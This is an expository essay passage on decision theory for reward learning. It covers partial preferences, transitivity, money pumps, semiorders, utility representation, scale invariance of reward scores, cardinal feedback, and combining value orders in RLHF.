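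In *Toy model piece #1*, a partial preference is a preorder. In the case that Armstrong considers typical, it sorts the worlds into separate chains, with an order inside each chain and no comparisons between chains. A world's utility is 2k − n, where k is its position in the chain, counting up from 0 at the bottom, and n is one less than the number of worlds in the chain. A world that the person does not compare with any other forms a chain of its own and has utility 0.

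Suppose a person ranks A ≻ B ≻ D and can't compare C with any of them. The formula gives A = 2, B = 0, D = −2 and C = 0. She ranked only three of the six pairs, and the formula added A ≻ C, B ~ C and C ≻ D. It also spaced A, B and D equally, though she never said that she prefers A to B as strongly as she prefers B to D.

The procedure's rankings can change for reasons unrelated to what the person values. In an example from a commenter on *Toy model piece #1*, a chain of four worlds gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, so the best world in the longer chain ranks first overall. The commenter then added two near-copies of the worst world to the chain of three, each differing by the position of one atom, with the person very slightly preferring the original. That chain now runs from −4 to 4, and its best world ranks first instead. Armstrong replied that such trivial differences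 belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. The commenter suspected that this only postpones the work until someone has to combine the preferences.

Armstrong soon replaced this version. *Toy model piece #4* fixes differences in utility only within a chain of comparisons, and *Toy model piece #5* combines many partial preferences by a kind of least-squares fit. Each stated preference has a weight, and the fit chooses utilities so that the gap between the two outcomes' utilities is as close as possible to that weight. If no chain connects two groups of worlds, the method gives both groups the same average utility.

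This version also creates rankings that nobody stated. Suppose a person says A ≻ B, B ≻ C and B ≻ D, all with weight 1, and has no view on how C compares with D. With B at 0, the fit puts A at 1 and both C and D at −1. Now she adds A ≻ C, also with weight 1, which already followed from A ≻ B and B ≻ C. The fit moves A to 2/3 and C to −2/3 but leaves D at −1, so C now ranks above D even though she still hasn't compared them.

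In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong encounters the problem himself. An imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes dislikes seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt towards the exit. It has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. Because the procedure gives both groups an average of 0, an egg near the start of the belt gets a positive utility and ranks above an egg on the floor. Armstrong calls these values very odd and says common sense would never make them positive. They disappear only because he also gave the robot a preference that only its preferences involving the sorting bins should matter.

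The person's own strict preferences are the ones she stated, plus any that follow from them by transitivity. Any other strict ranking in the finished utility function came from the procedure, and a different procedure could have reversed it without contradicting anything she said.

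## Transitivity of preference and of indifference

If a person prefers A to B and B to C, it seems safe to conclude, without asking her, that she prefers A to C. That conclusion relies on transitivity, which for a complete relation combines two requirements:

- Transitive preference: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.
- Transitive indifference: if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z.

The mixed cases follow from transitivity of preference and of indifference. Suppose x ≻ y and y ~ z. If x ~ z, transitivity of indifference would give x ~ y, and if z ≻ x, transitivity of preference would give z ≻ y. Both contradict our assumptions, so x ≻ z.

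The most dramatic failure of transitive preference is a cycle of strict preferences, x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, and most arguments for transitivity are against cycles. Transitive indifference is harder to defend, because a person can violate it just by failing to notice small differences.

### A sensible rule that produces a cycle

Suppose a rater gives three new answers a score from 1 to 3 on each of three criteria:

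| | Honesty | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

She prefers whichever of two answers wins on more criteria. A beats B on honesty and warmth, B beats C on honesty and brevity, and C beats A on warmth and brevity. So A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and no ranking fits. (A majority vote can run in a cycle in the same way, with voters in place of criteria.)

The rule produces a cycle because it counts wins and ignores their size. A beats B by one point on honesty and one on warmth, but loses by two on brevity. Adding up the points would remove the cycle, since each answer totals six, but only by assuming that a point of honesty is worth a point of brevity. A rater could use the rule for a long time without noticing that it can produce cycles. If the three criteria ranked three answers independently and at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations,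 about 6%, would give a cycle.

### The money pump

The standard argument that cycles are irrational is the money pump, in which someone with cyclic preferences pays for a thing she already had. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells it as a story about a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close and the higher salary when they are far apart, so A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. She holds contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange:

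1. She prefers C to A, so she pays to exchange A for C.
2. She prefers B to C, so she pays to exchange C for B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays to exchange B for A.

She has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

A single payment is enough for the argument. Let A⁻ be contract A minus a small fee, charged at the third exchange. The argument works only if she prefers A⁻ to B, which she will if the fee is small enough and having A rather than B is worth any money to her.

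The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that she could see where the trades were leading. If she couldn't, her loss would show only that the dean knew more than she did. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, work out what she should do if she knows all the offers in advance and the trading stops when she refuses one. They use backward induction, predicting her last choice first and working back. If she ever held B, she would pay the fee to get A. Exchanging C for B would therefore leave her with A⁻, which she likes less than C. So she accepts the first exchange, refuses the second and keeps C without paying anything.

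Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a version that works on people who reason this way. The exploiter makes one offer in each of three rounds and repeats any offer the person refuses. She will accept any offer in the last round, because she prefers each offer to what she holds. If she took C in the first round, accepting B in the second leads to A⁻, and refusing it leads to B, because the exploiter offers B again and she accepts. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she accepts B in the second round. Similar reasoning shows that if she refused C in the first round, she would end up with B. Her first choice therefore determines whether she ends up with A⁻ or B, so she takes C and goes on to make all three exchanges.

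This version has a weakness. To make her first choice, she must predict what she would do after refusing, but by her own reasoning refusing is irrational. A person who had just acted irrationally might do so again, and if she expects that, the calculation can give a different result.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by changing the order of the offers. She starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

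| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a small fee to keep A | A⁻ | B, from offer 2 | accept |
| 2. Exchange A for B | B | C, from offer 3 | accept |
| 3. Exchange A for C | C | A | accept |

Read from the bottom up, the table shows that she would take C at the third offer, so she would take B at the second and therefore pay the fee at the first. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. Since each recommended choice ends the trading, the argument needs no assumption about how she would behave after an irrational choice. Refusing the first offer can't be rational, because if it were, she would still be rational at the second, where she would foreseeably take B, and she prefers A⁻ to B. The scheme extends to cycles of any length. If each of her preferences survives an extra cost of one cent, she can lose more than $1,000,000 over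 a long enough series of offers.

One reply is that she could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and keep to that plan. The musician in the previous section protected herself in a similar way, by turning down careers worse than one she had given up. But the musician was choosing between careers she couldn't compare, so her rule never made her act against a preference. To keep A without paying, the person with the cycle has to refuse C at the third offer even though she prefers it to A. Gustafsson rejects the use of such resolutions to defend cyclic preferences.

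His argument also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to exploitation in some possible situation, however unlikely. He says it isn't meant to show that cycles have bad effects. A rater with cyclic preferences may never meet anyone like the dean. I think the argument gives her a good reason to reconsider a cycle once she notices it, but it doesn't justify a developer in assuming that raters have no cycles.

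### Cycles in a rater's replies

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that developers should impose transitivity. They cite experiments in which people who accept transitivity as a principle violate it in their choices. They attribute this mainly to people losing track when there are many options, so an AI that copied the violations would be copying mistakes. They recommend adding every comparison that follows by transitivity after each reply and never asking about those pairs, so that the finished data can't contain a cycle.

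This works well if the cycle is a slip. But for the rater who counts wins, the result depends on which questions come first. If the developer asks about A and B and then about B and C, the procedure infers A ≻ C and records A ≻ B ≻ C. Starting with a different two pairs gives B ≻ C ≻ A or C ≻ A ≻ B, so any of the three answers can rank first. In each case she would have contradicted the inferred preference if asked about the third pair, but the record would not show this.

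A standard reward model also rules out cycles, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible for numbers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add a second component. Each answer gets an ordinary reward r and also a vector v, and the strength of the preference for x over y is

r(x) − r(y) + v(x)ᵀ W v(y),

where W is a matrix chosen so that swapping x and y reverses the sign of the last term. In the simplest case the vectors are points on a circle, and the term is the sine of the angle between them, counted as positive in one direction and negative in the other. Three answers with equal rewards, spaced evenly around the circle, then form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. No answer is best, so training has to aim for something else. Huang and colleagues use a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of answers that no rival beats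 on average. For this cycle it gives each answer a third of the time.

Huang and colleagues' model improved on a Bradley–Terry reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, by 1.23% for the small model Gemma-2B-it. This improvement is weak evidence that raters have cyclic preferences, since a more flexible model can fit data better for other reasons. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier literature for evidence of cycles in human preferences.

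### Luce's cups of coffee

The psychologist Duncan Luce argued that indifference is not always transitive, using an example about coffee that Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and is given 401 cups. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which contradicts their preference for the first.

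To keep a weak order, we would have to say that the person strictly prefers some cup in the row to its neighbour, although nobody could taste the difference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, attributes this problem to the assumption that people can discriminate utility perfectly. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, likewise say that weak orders imply virtually perfect discrimination.

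The same failure can occur with only three outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and a person notices a difference only if it is greater than 1. Then A ~ B and B ~ C, but C ≻ A. Unlike the cycle, this pattern can arise without an odd rule for combining criteria.

A money pump is a weak argument against this pattern, because the person, like the musician, can refuse the exchanges that would leave her worse off. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity assumes that making one of two tied outcomes slightly worse always breaks the tie, which isn't true when a person has a threshold.

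But failures of transitive indifference can turn into cycles of preference. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar for her health. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Breaking ties in favour of less sugar therefore leaves her preferring one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

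The same can happen to annotators. The instructions described in the first section put correctness first and allowed length to count only between answers that were otherwise tied. They yield a weak order only if annotators detect every difference in correctness. Suppose A, B and C score 0, 0.7 and 1.4 for correctness, the threshold is still 1, and A is the shortest answer and C the longest. An annotator who follows the instructions as well as she can and prefers the shorter answer in a tie will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

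### Semiorders and interval orders

Luce's solution was the semiorder, which keeps the scores but adds a threshold. Its modern definition comes from Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes (1958). A relation ≻ is a semiorder if, for all outcomes w, x, y and z:

1. x ≻ x never holds.
2. If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
3. If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Scott and Suppes proved that a preference relation ≻ on a finite set of outcomes is a semiorder exactly when there are scores u for the outcomes and a positive threshold δ such that x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

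A threshold implies the conditions. In condition 2, w is more than δ above x, and y is more than δ above z. If z is no higher than x, then w is also more than δ above z. If z is higher than x, then y is more than δ above x. In condition 3, w is more than 2δ above y, so z can't be within δ of both w and y.

A single threshold is too rigid if people find some outcomes harder to judge than others. An interval order gives each outcome x a range of values, from l(x) to h(x), and x ≻ y holds if all of x's range lies above all of y's. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that a relation on a finite set can be represented by such ranges exactly when it meets conditions 1 and 2. Davis-Stober and colleagues credit Boris Mirkin with the same result independently. If all the ranges have the same length, the relation is a semiorder.

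| Structure | What each outcome gets | x ≻ y when | Number on 4 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak order | a score u(x) | u(x) > u(y) | 75 |
| Semiorder | a score u(x), with one threshold δ for all | u(x) > u(y) + δ | 183 |
| Interval order | a range from l(x) to h(x) | l(x) > h(y) | 207 |

An example with four answers shows the difference between a semiorder and an interval order. Suppose a rater ranks A ≻ B ≻ D but has no preference between C and any of them, perhaps because C is long and technical. These preferences aren't a semiorder because the rater prefers neither A to C nor C to D, which breaks condition 3. They are an interval order, with ranges of 5–6 for A, 3–4 for B, 1–2 for D and 0–7 for C.

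Neither structure can describe the rater in the small-improvement argument. She prefers C⁺ to C and B⁺ to B, so Condition 2 requires C⁺ ≻ B or B⁺ ≻ C, but she has neither preference. Of the 219 partial orders on four items, the 12 that aren't interval orders all have this pattern of two ranked pairs with no preference between them. So a researcher who finds this pattern, and can rule out careless replies, has evidence of something other than limited discrimination.

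### Forcing a threshold into a weak order

When a person's judgements are A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A, every weak order gets at least one of the three wrong. Three weak orders get exactly one wrong:

- C ≻ A ~ B, which separates B from C.
- B ~ C ≻ A, which separates A from B.
- A ~ B ~ C, which drops her only strict preference.

Her judgements give no reason to choose one of these over the others. The order C ≻ B ≻ A contradicts two of her three judgements, but it matches the underlying scores. A developer can recover it from indirect evidence. For example, C beats A but not B, which suggests that B is better than A. More generally, the developer can rank x at least as high as y if x beats everything y beats and everything that beats x also beats y. In a semiorder this always gives a weak order, because an outcome with a higher score meets both conditions against one with a lower score. But the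 result describes the scores that best explain her judgements, and she would still call A and B equally good if shown only those two.

Treating undetected differences as true ties can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a developer releases three successive versions of a chatbot, whose answers have scores of 1.4, 0.7 and 0. Users compare each new version only with the one before and notice no change either time. If the developer records two ties and assumes that indifference is transitive, they will conclude that the third version is as good as the first, although users would notice the difference side by side. Comparing each release with an older version as well as the previous one would reveal the decline.

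### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of transitivity can also argue that an apparent violation is not a real one. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. Offered only mountaineering or home, she goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Her preferences look cyclic, but "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" may be different outcomes, since only the second involves cowardice. If so, she ranks "home instead of Rome" above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above "home instead of mountaineering", which is a transitive ordering.

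This is plausible here, but John Broome pointed out that without limits the same move makes transitivity empty. In the form with six pairs from the first section, each of the four answers appears beside three others, so it becomes three outcomes, such as "A beside B" and "A beside C". That makes 12 outcomes, each in just one pair. Transitivity constrains the answers only when an outcome appears in more than one comparison, so all 729 ways of filling in the form are now compatible with a weak order, instead of 75. If the rater picked A over B and B over C, we can no longer infer anything from that about A and C.

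Redescription also creates comparisons that nobody can test. Twelve outcomes form 66 pairs, and only six of those pairs can be offered as choices. The traveller, for example, may prefer mountaineering to "home when the alternative is Rome". That preference would restore the cycle, but no one can offer her this choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to home isn't Rome.

Redescribing outcomes also threatens the money pump argument. A person could say that she prefers B to "paying for A when I could have kept it free", even though she otherwise prefers A⁻ to B. Gustafsson limits redescription by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. On his view, it is irrational to care about having missed the chance to keep A free, so the redescription fails. The traveller may care about cowardice, but not about which alternative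 she was offered. Her outcome should therefore be described as "home without being a coward". She could face a choice between that and mountaineering if, for instance, an avalanche warning made staying at home prudent rather than cowardly. If her preferences still form a cycle under this description, the cycle is genuine.

With such a limit, transitivity again rules out some patterns of preference, but only after someone has decided which differences a person may reasonably care about. Suppose a rater prefers an answer when it appears beside a long one, because it then looks concise. The student who asked the question will see only one answer, so the comparison shouldn't matter, and a developer can fairly count the answer as the same outcome in every pair. But an answer that suits a student who was ill may not suit one who forgot the assignment, so the developer has good reason to describe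 those outcomes separately.

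## From an order to numerical scores

RLHF trains a model on numbers, so a developer who starts with a weak order has to turn it into scores. If the set of outcomes is finite, this is easy: let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. For the order A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D, A scores 4, B and C each score 3, and D scores 1.

The same recipe reproduces every finite weak order:

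- If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. So u(x) ≥ u(y).
- If x ≽ y fails, then completeness gives y ≻ x, and so u(y) ≥ u(x) by the first case. But y's count includes y itself and x's count doesn't, so u(y) > u(x).

Together, the two cases show that x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

On an infinite set the count may be infinite, but the proof still works with a small change if the set is countable, meaning its members can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The first outcome on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and u(x) is the total weight of the outcomes that x is at least as good as. This total never exceeds 1, and because every weight is positive, both cases of the proof hold as before.

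A chatbot's possible answers form a countable set, because each is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, and such strings can be listed by length and then alphabetically. Every complete and transitive order on these answers therefore has a utility function, including the rule from the first section that puts correctness first and uses length only to break ties. A utility function may still be hard to find. In this construction, an answer's score depends on how it compares with every other possible answer.

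### Strict priority between continuous quantities

Consequences, unlike texts, can vary continuously. Suppose each outcome is a pair (s, t), where s is its safety, t is how fast it arrives, and each can be any real number from 0 to 1. A person ranks outcomes by safety, and by speed only when safety is exactly equal. Her order is complete and transitive, but no utility function reproduces it.

A weak order has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set Z of outcomes such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. Mathematicians call such a set order-dense. For the real numbers, the fractions serve as Z, since a fraction lies between any two different numbers. The condition goes back to Georg Cantor's work on linear orders and to a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954.

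To see why the condition is enough, list the members of Z and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let u(x) be the total weight of every z in Z with x ≽ z, plus the total weight of every z in Z with x ≻ z. If x ≽ y, both totals are at least as large for x as for y, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. If z ≻ y, x's first total includes z and y's doesn't. If z ~ y, x's second total includes z and y's doesn't. In both cases, u(x) > u(y).

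Strict priority fails the condition. At every level of safety s, the fast outcome (s, 1) ranks above the slow outcome (s, 0), so Z must have a member between them. Safer outcomes rank above both and less safe ones rank below both, so that member must have safety s. Z would then need a different member for every real number from 0 to 1, and there are too many of those to list.

If the developer rounds safety to two decimal places, the score 101s + t exactly reproduces the strict priority of safety over speed, because the smallest difference in safety changes the score by 1.01 and the largest difference in speed changes it by 1. Without rounding, no weight is large enough. With a weight of 1,000, for example, a full point of speed still outweighs a safety gain of less than 0.001. So a developer who uses a large weight to imitate strict priority adds an exchange rate between safety and speed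 that isn't in the person's order.

Continuity rules out such orders. A preference is continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, every outcome close enough to x is also preferred to every outcome close enough to y. The person above prefers (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0), but any reduction in the first outcome's safety reverses her preference. Debreu proved that on spaces like this one, every complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function, so the score doesn't jump when the outcome barely changes. Continuity excludes no preferences over text, because different answers differ by at least one character and so can't be arbitrarily close. A small edit can also matter a great deal, such as adding the word "not".

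### One order, many scores

If an order has one utility function, it has infinitely many. Any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function gives another, and any two utility functions for the same order differ only by such a transformation. The scores 4, 3, 3 and 1 represent the rater's order as well as 100, 3, 3 and −50 do. A scores 1 more than B in the first set and 97 more in the second, so we can't infer from either difference how much she prefers A.

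*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the standard vocabulary of measurement scales to AI. On an ordinal scale, such as a leaderboard, only the ranking has meaning, so any increasing transformation of the scores is allowed. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the only allowed transformations have the form ax + b with a > 0, so one can also compare differences.

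Whether the missing information matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this question for reward learning in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even unlimited data usually fit many reward functions, but this is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended use. Best-of-N selection meets this condition because every increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same answer ranked first, but training on expected reward can produce different policies under different transformations.

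Suppose a model can always give the student B, the middling answer. It can instead attempt a full draft, which turns out to be A, the best answer, 40% of the time and D, the worst, 60% of the time.

| Scores for D, B and A | Expected reward of always giving B | Expected reward of attempting the draft | Policy that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.8 | always give B |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 4 | attempt the draft |

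Both sets of scores rank A ≻ B ≻ D, so the developer can't tell from this order which policy the rater would want. The choice changes once A's score passes 2.5.

If the model could produce A every time, doing so would maximise its score under either set of scores. The spacing between scores matters only when something prevents or discourages this, such as limited ability or the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. With that penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give D, B or A, and γ is 1. The scores 0, 1, 2 raise A's probability to 67%, while 0, 1, 10 raise it to more than 99.9%.

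Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give a more realistic case in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Suppose two answers beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would barely notice the difference, but training with ordinary Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which keeps the ranking but reduces the factor to 1.01. When they trained a small PaLM 2 model on each kind of score, the transformed scores gave higher win rates, as judged by other language models, for the same distance from the starting model.

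Developers can remove some of the arbitrariness, for example by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that this makes any two reward functions identical if they differ only in scale and zero point. But the relative spacing of the scores remains arbitrary. If the three answers are equally common, the scores 0, 1, 2 become −1.22, 0, 1.22, and the scores 0, 1, 10 become −0.82, −0.59, 1.41.

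*InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with the answer's rank among the starting model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying an increasing transformation to the original scores doesn't change the result, so training uses only their order. The gap between two answers now depends on how often the starting model produces answers ranked between them. If most of its answers fall between B and A, that gap will be large even if the rater cares little about the difference.

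### Preferences over gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person's preferences can fix the spacing, provided that she ranks gambles as well as outcomes. Write px + (1 − p)y for a gamble that gives x with probability p and y otherwise. Their theorem needs four axioms, here with x, y and z standing for any gambles, including sure outcomes:

- Completeness and transitivity: the two conditions for a weak order, now applied to gambles.
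- Continuity: if x ≻ y ≻ z, then some gamble between x and z is better than y, and another, with a higher chance of z, is worse than y.
- Independence: if x ≻ y, then px + (1 − p)z ≻ py + (1 − p)z for every z and every p above 0.

If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. Any other function that does this has the form au + b with a > 0, so her preferences determine u except for its scale and zero point.

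This continuity axiom concerns small changes in probability, whereas Debreu's concerns small changes in the outcomes. A person violates this axiom if she would refuse any chance of a fatal medical error, however small, in return for better style. Because she gives strict priority to avoiding the error, no finite penalty for it in a reward function can represent her preferences.

The theorem also suggests a way to measure u. If we set u(D) = 0 and u(A) = 1, then u(B) is the probability p at which the rater is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and D otherwise. A rater who scores D, B and A as 0, 1 and 2 is indifferent at 50%, and one who scores them as 0, 1 and 10 is indifferent at 10%. These raters would make the same choice in every comparison between single answers but disagree about some gambles.

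RLHF data contain only choices between finished answers, not between such gambles. Each answer is arguably a gamble over consequences, since she doesn't know whether the professor will accept the draft. But nobody records the probabilities she has in mind, so we can't infer from her choice how she weighs them.

In *Lecture 8* of his online course, Lambert says that RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify fitting a single numerical reward, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF. He says preferences drift, depend on framing, have many dimensions, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. These are mostly doubts about whether raters have a stable order. Even if a rater satisfied all four axioms, comparing only single answers would not determine the spacing between her scores. Some theoretical work fixes the spacing by assumption. For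 example, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes in its analysis of RLHF that the reward model's score for an answer equals the probability that the answer is acceptable.

### The case for asking how much better

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that developers should collect cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another. It proves that no training algorithm can always select the most preferred available model if its only data are ordinal comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

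The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their comparisons are identical, any algorithm that learns only from comparisons gives both developers the same model, so one of them doesn't get the model they prefer. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error and the other improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first is far better.

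Asking about gambles on one prompt at a time would fix each prompt's scores only up to a separate scale, so the developer still couldn't compare a gain on one prompt with a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum instead apply the four axioms to preferences over whole models. A model's value is then the sum, over all prompts, of the expected reward of its answers. All prompts must share the same scale, though their zero points can differ.

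To obtain a common scale, they use money. A labeler states the most she would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and training fits the difference in reward to that amount. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough such data, maximising expected reward always selects the most preferred model. The proof takes the amounts to be accurate and assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeler. (Bradley–Terry training infers score differences from how often people choose each answer, but they note that nearly everyone would choose both a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected medical error.)

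Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labelers, who said that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. The amounts were hypothetical, and some judgements used a reference improvement as the unit instead of dollars. On a small separate set, different labelers agreed about 67% of the time. The researchers then ran three experiments comparing ordinary DPO with a version trained on the amounts.

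In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on the amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as right if the labeler likes both models equally. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, since it tests the amounts against a judgement not used for training. Ordinary DPO, which uses only plain choices, was already right in most cases, at least with three prompts.

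The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people. One version of Mistral-7B, a small language model, learned from the exact differences in reward, and another learned only from which answer scored higher. The first earned about 50% more reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second after 14,000. But the labels had no noise and came from the same kind of score used to measure success, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit than an estimate of it.

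The third experiment trained the same model on the real judgements:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer favoured | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only where the better answer differs in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only where it differs in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

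The pattern fits the theory, since training on the amounts slightly lowers accuracy on style and slightly raises it on substance. But the gains are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for them. The gains also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. On the measure weighted by amounts, the advantage was 3.9 percentage points at the main setting, 5.4 at a stronger one and 28.4 at a weaker one.

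### How much an order can guarantee

The impossibility theorem concerns finding the best model, but a developer may be satisfied with one that is better than the starting model. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that the order is enough to find such a model. Suppose the reward model meets the repaired condition from the second section, so that it gives a truly better answer a higher score. Then the policy that maximises expected reward, with the usual penalty, has a higher true expected reward than the starting model, whatever the spacing of the scores. The only other assumptions are that the starting model gives every answer a nonzero probability and that the answers are not all equally good.

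The result holds because training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score, which moves probability from worse answers to better ones. It also addresses the medical example, because if training improves the model's answers to every prompt, the model as a whole improves no matter how much each prompt matters. Nobody then has to weigh the medical fix against the improvements in style.

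I think this is the best available defence of training on plain comparisons, but it holds only if the model can improve on every prompt at once. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during ordinary DPO training, 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, even though the average loss fell. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and once improving one prompt's results makes another's worse, the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't cover the student's case, where the model can only choose between always giving B and attempting the draft. If the model starts by always giving B and the true scores are 0, 1 and 2, training it with a reward model that assigns 0, 1 and 10 makes the results worse, even though the order is right.

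A developer could also aim only to win comparisons, without measuring how good answers are. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a form of win rate against a rival model is the only measure of a model that respects both the recorded preferences and how often each prompt and answer occurs. The developer may still first apply any increasing function to the probability of winning, for example to reward near-unanimous wins more than narrow ones. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and nothing restricts the policy, every such function favours the same policy, which always gives the top-scoring answer, but otherwise the choice of function can matter. No function helps with the medical example if people pick the corrected spelling and the corrected medical advice equally often, because every function then gives both corrections the same value.

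## One order for each value, and how they are combined

A person who cares about several things may rank the same outcomes differently for each of them. If the student simply forgot the assignment, answers A and D both contain invented excuses. A rater might then rank the four answers in two ways:

- Helpfulness: A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D
- Honesty: B ~ C ≻ A ~ D

She finds A more helpful than B but less honest, so we can't tell from these two orders which answer she prefers overall.

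Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, build a formal model from orders like these. Their outcomes can be options or the consequences of choosing them. With the better outcome on the left, the model has four parts:

- A value is represented by a weak order, in which x ≽ᵢ y means that x is at least as aligned with value i as y is.
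- A grounding is a set of such orders, one for each value. It says what the values mean in a particular domain.
- A person's value system is a further weak order over the same outcomes, derived from the grounding.
- The value system of a society consists of a grounding, one or more value systems based on it, and an assignment of each person to one of them.

Two people can therefore share a grounding, agreeing that B is more honest than A, and still have different value systems because one of them cares more about honesty. (The wording after the paper's definition of a value system reverses the direction of the symbol. The formula that follows gives the better outcome the higher score, as here.)

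To derive a value system, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each value a score uᵢ that reproduces its order. They allow any function of these scores in principle, but in practice they use a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₘuₘ(x),

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. This step adds information, because the grounding contains only orders and each order has many possible scores.

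An earlier paper, *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), starts with degrees of preference instead. For each value, a number from −1 to 1 records how much a person prefers one state of the world to another. With plain averages, the result is the same whether one averages over values or over people first. But an average of such numbers need not give an order. If each value contributes 1 when the first option is better on that value and −1 when it is worse, the average depends only on how many values favor each option, and the preferences of the rater who compared answers on honesty, warmth and brevity form a cycle again.

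### Learning the scores and the weights

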